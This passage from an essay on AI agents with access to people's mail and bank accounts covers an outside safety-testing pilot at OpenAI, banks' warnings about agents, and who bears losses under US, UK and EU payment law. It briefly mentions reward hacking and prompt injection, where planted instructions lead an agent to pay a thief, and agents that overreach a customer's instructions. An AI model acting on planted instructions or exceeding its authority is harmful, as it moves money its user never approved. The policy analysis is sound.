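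Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and review its tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. They will see transcripts and the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce accepts no payment for the work and controls its report's conclusions, which removes part of the incentive that made TRUSTe's seal less trustworthy. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models. Transluce has promised to disclose which requests OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee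 level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

None of this helps the owner decide whether to connect her mailbox. Transluce is examining how well OpenAI tests its models, while she needs to know what a dot will do with a hostile email and how much damage could follow. Wei and colleagues' attacks on OpenClaw are more relevant, but they didn't cover the products most people buy.

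To produce results that consumers could use, testers would have to connect a finished product at its default settings to a realistic mailbox, let attackers adapt, and repeat the test after each major update. They would also have to report which accounts experts consider the product suitable for, for example a calendar but not a mailbox. Embedded assessments could still help consumers indirectly, because a regulator, an insurer or a consumer magazine can read a technical report, and a company that expects publication has a reason to fix problems first.

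### The banks' warning

Banks have to deal with agents whether or not anyone certifies them, since some customers have already given agents access to their accounts. On 22 September 2026, six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and ING, published principles for shopping agents. They warned of scams, fraud and data privacy breaches, and said the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They worried that agents ask for card details and type them straight into websites, and that agents may steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection, a choice few shoppers would notice.

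The banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction. They also want a record of what the customer requested and authorized, and of what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes how a bank may now see what an agent spent but not what the shopper had authorized. Without such a record, neither side can easily prove whether the agent misunderstood, overreached or followed instructions. ChatGPT Wallet creates a record for each purchase, which sharing a password with an agent does not do.

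The warning is credible, but the banks have a commercial interest in it. Visa has advised financial institutions that technology platforms may control the agents, leaving banks to process other companies' decisions at low margins. Rules about disclosure and payment methods would help banks avoid that and would also protect their customers. The banks also asked that people be free to choose their agent and that different systems work together, which would limit the power of large platforms and could benefit customers too.

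### After a customer shares her password

In the United States, personal accounts are covered by Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits how much a bank can make a customer pay for an unauthorized transfer, and the bank can make her pay only if it gave her certain information beforehand. After a card or code is lost or stolen, the limit is $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, and usually $500 if she takes longer. If she leaves an unauthorized transfer on her statement unreported for more than 60 days, there is no limit on what she can owe for later transfers.

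These limits may not help someone who gave an agent her login. The rule excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave a card, code or other means of access (an "access device"), according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. For example, if a customer lets a family member make transfers and the relative takes more than agreed, the customer bears the whole loss until she tells the bank that the relative's permission has ended. This example comes from an official interpretation, an older version of which appears in *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*.

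Regulators wrote that example for people, and how far it applies to an agent depends on what went wrong.

| What happened | The bank's argument | The customer's argument |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid the wrong person by mistake | She gave it the login, so it is like a relative who exceeded her instructions | She never asked for this payment, and an agent is not a "person" |
| Planted instructions made the agent pay a thief | The agent she let in made the transfer | The thief caused the transfer by fraud and never had her permission |
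| A thief got the password from the agent and logged in | She chose to share the password | She never gave the thief access |

The customer's case is strongest in the last row. According to a summary by Memcyco, which sells fraud protection, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau guidance treats a transfer as unauthorized when a third party obtained the login by fraud and used it to make the transfer. In the first row, arguing that the agent is not a person could hurt the customer's case, because a court might decide that the agent is a tool and that the customer made the payment. The middle row matters most for prompt injection, and no published ruling seems to settle it. Lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

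Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers liable by contract for what AI agents do with their accounts, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). Federal law doesn't let a bank's terms remove Regulation E's protection, so these terms alone can't settle the disputed cases. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers, according to *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026). In June, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed extending protection to "fraudulently induced" transfers.

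Regulation E covers accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The small-business owner's account probably falls outside it, so she may have none of this protection.

She would be better protected in Britain, where the Payment Services Regulations 2017 give the smallest businesses much the same rights as consumers. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer loses at most £35. But she bears the full loss if she was grossly negligent with her security details. Gross negligence means much more than ordinary carelessness, and it is unclear whether giving a password to a well-known agent would qualify. Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most victims whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. That rule assumes that a person was deceived, and it isn't clear whether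 it also applies when an agent was. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* calls liability for agents' purchases unresolved and looks to a review by the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, to address it.

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive similarly limits a customer's loss to €50, with the same exception for gross negligence. It also requires banks to check a customer's identity in two independent ways for most online payments, and to tie the approval to a particular amount and payee. An agent that has only her password should be unable to pay a thief. If a bank skips the check, the customer normally bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. Britain kept a version of these requirements after leaving the EU. The requirements protect even people who have never heard of prompt injection, although a customer who approves whatever her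 agent asks for loses much of that protection.

### Who should pay

Banks argue that they shouldn't have to insure software they neither chose nor inspected. *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* (Collins, 2026) reports one bank's advice, and a customer who ignores it takes a risk that others avoid. Suppose a bank has a million customers, 50,000 of them share a login with an agent, and 1% of those lose $2,000 each in a year. Refunding them would cost $1 million, which the bank could recover by charging every customer $1, including the 950,000 who took no risk, or by charging agent users $20 each. It could also block agents, as JPMorgan and Schwab have done, but people who rely on an agent to manage their money would lose that help.

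The argument for making banks cover losses is that they can reduce the risk and their customers mostly can't. A bank can delay payments to new recipients, offer a read-only connection or limit how much money an agent can move. Anderson's comparison of cash machines suggests that banks take such measures more seriously when they bear the losses. If customers always paid, banks would have less reason to build safer ways for agents to access accounts.

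Agent makers can do more than banks to prevent an agent from being misled, and making them pay for thefts could drive unsafe products off the market. In the earlier market example, a safe agent cost $14 a month to supply and had a 0.1% monthly risk of theft, while an unsafe one cost $2 and had a 2% risk. If the maker must refund $1,000 for each theft, refunds add an average of $1 a month to the cost of the safe agent and $20 to the cost of the unsafe one. At a price of $20 a month, the maker of the safe agent earns $5 a month and the maker of the unsafe one loses $2.

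The effect of liability depends on customers noticing the thefts and proving what caused them. If they succeed in one case out of four, refunds add only $5 to the cost of the unsafe agent, and its maker earns $13 a month while the safe agent's maker earns $5.75. Liability also favours large companies. OpenAI and Meta could absorb a bad month of refunds, but a start-up with a safer product might be unable to buy insurance, and OpenClaw is free software that may have no company to pay refunds.

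British and EU law already has refund rules that could suit AI agents. If a licensed payment service makes an unauthorised payment from a customer's account, the bank refunds the customer first, then recovers the money from the service if the service was responsible, so the customer doesn't have to work out whose software failed. This works because the service identifies itself and connects through an official route, which an agent using a borrowed password does not do. Extending the rules to agents would give people a good reason to stop sharing passwords, provided that their bank offered another way for agents to connect.

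Banks could abuse their control over official connections for agents. According to *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026), some of the banks that block agents are helping to design Meta's official connection. If each bank admits only its chosen partners, customers may get a safer connection but a smaller choice of agents, probably from the largest companies. Requiring banks to admit any agent that meets a published security standard would keep the market open, but someone would have to test the agents strictly enough to reject those that fall short.
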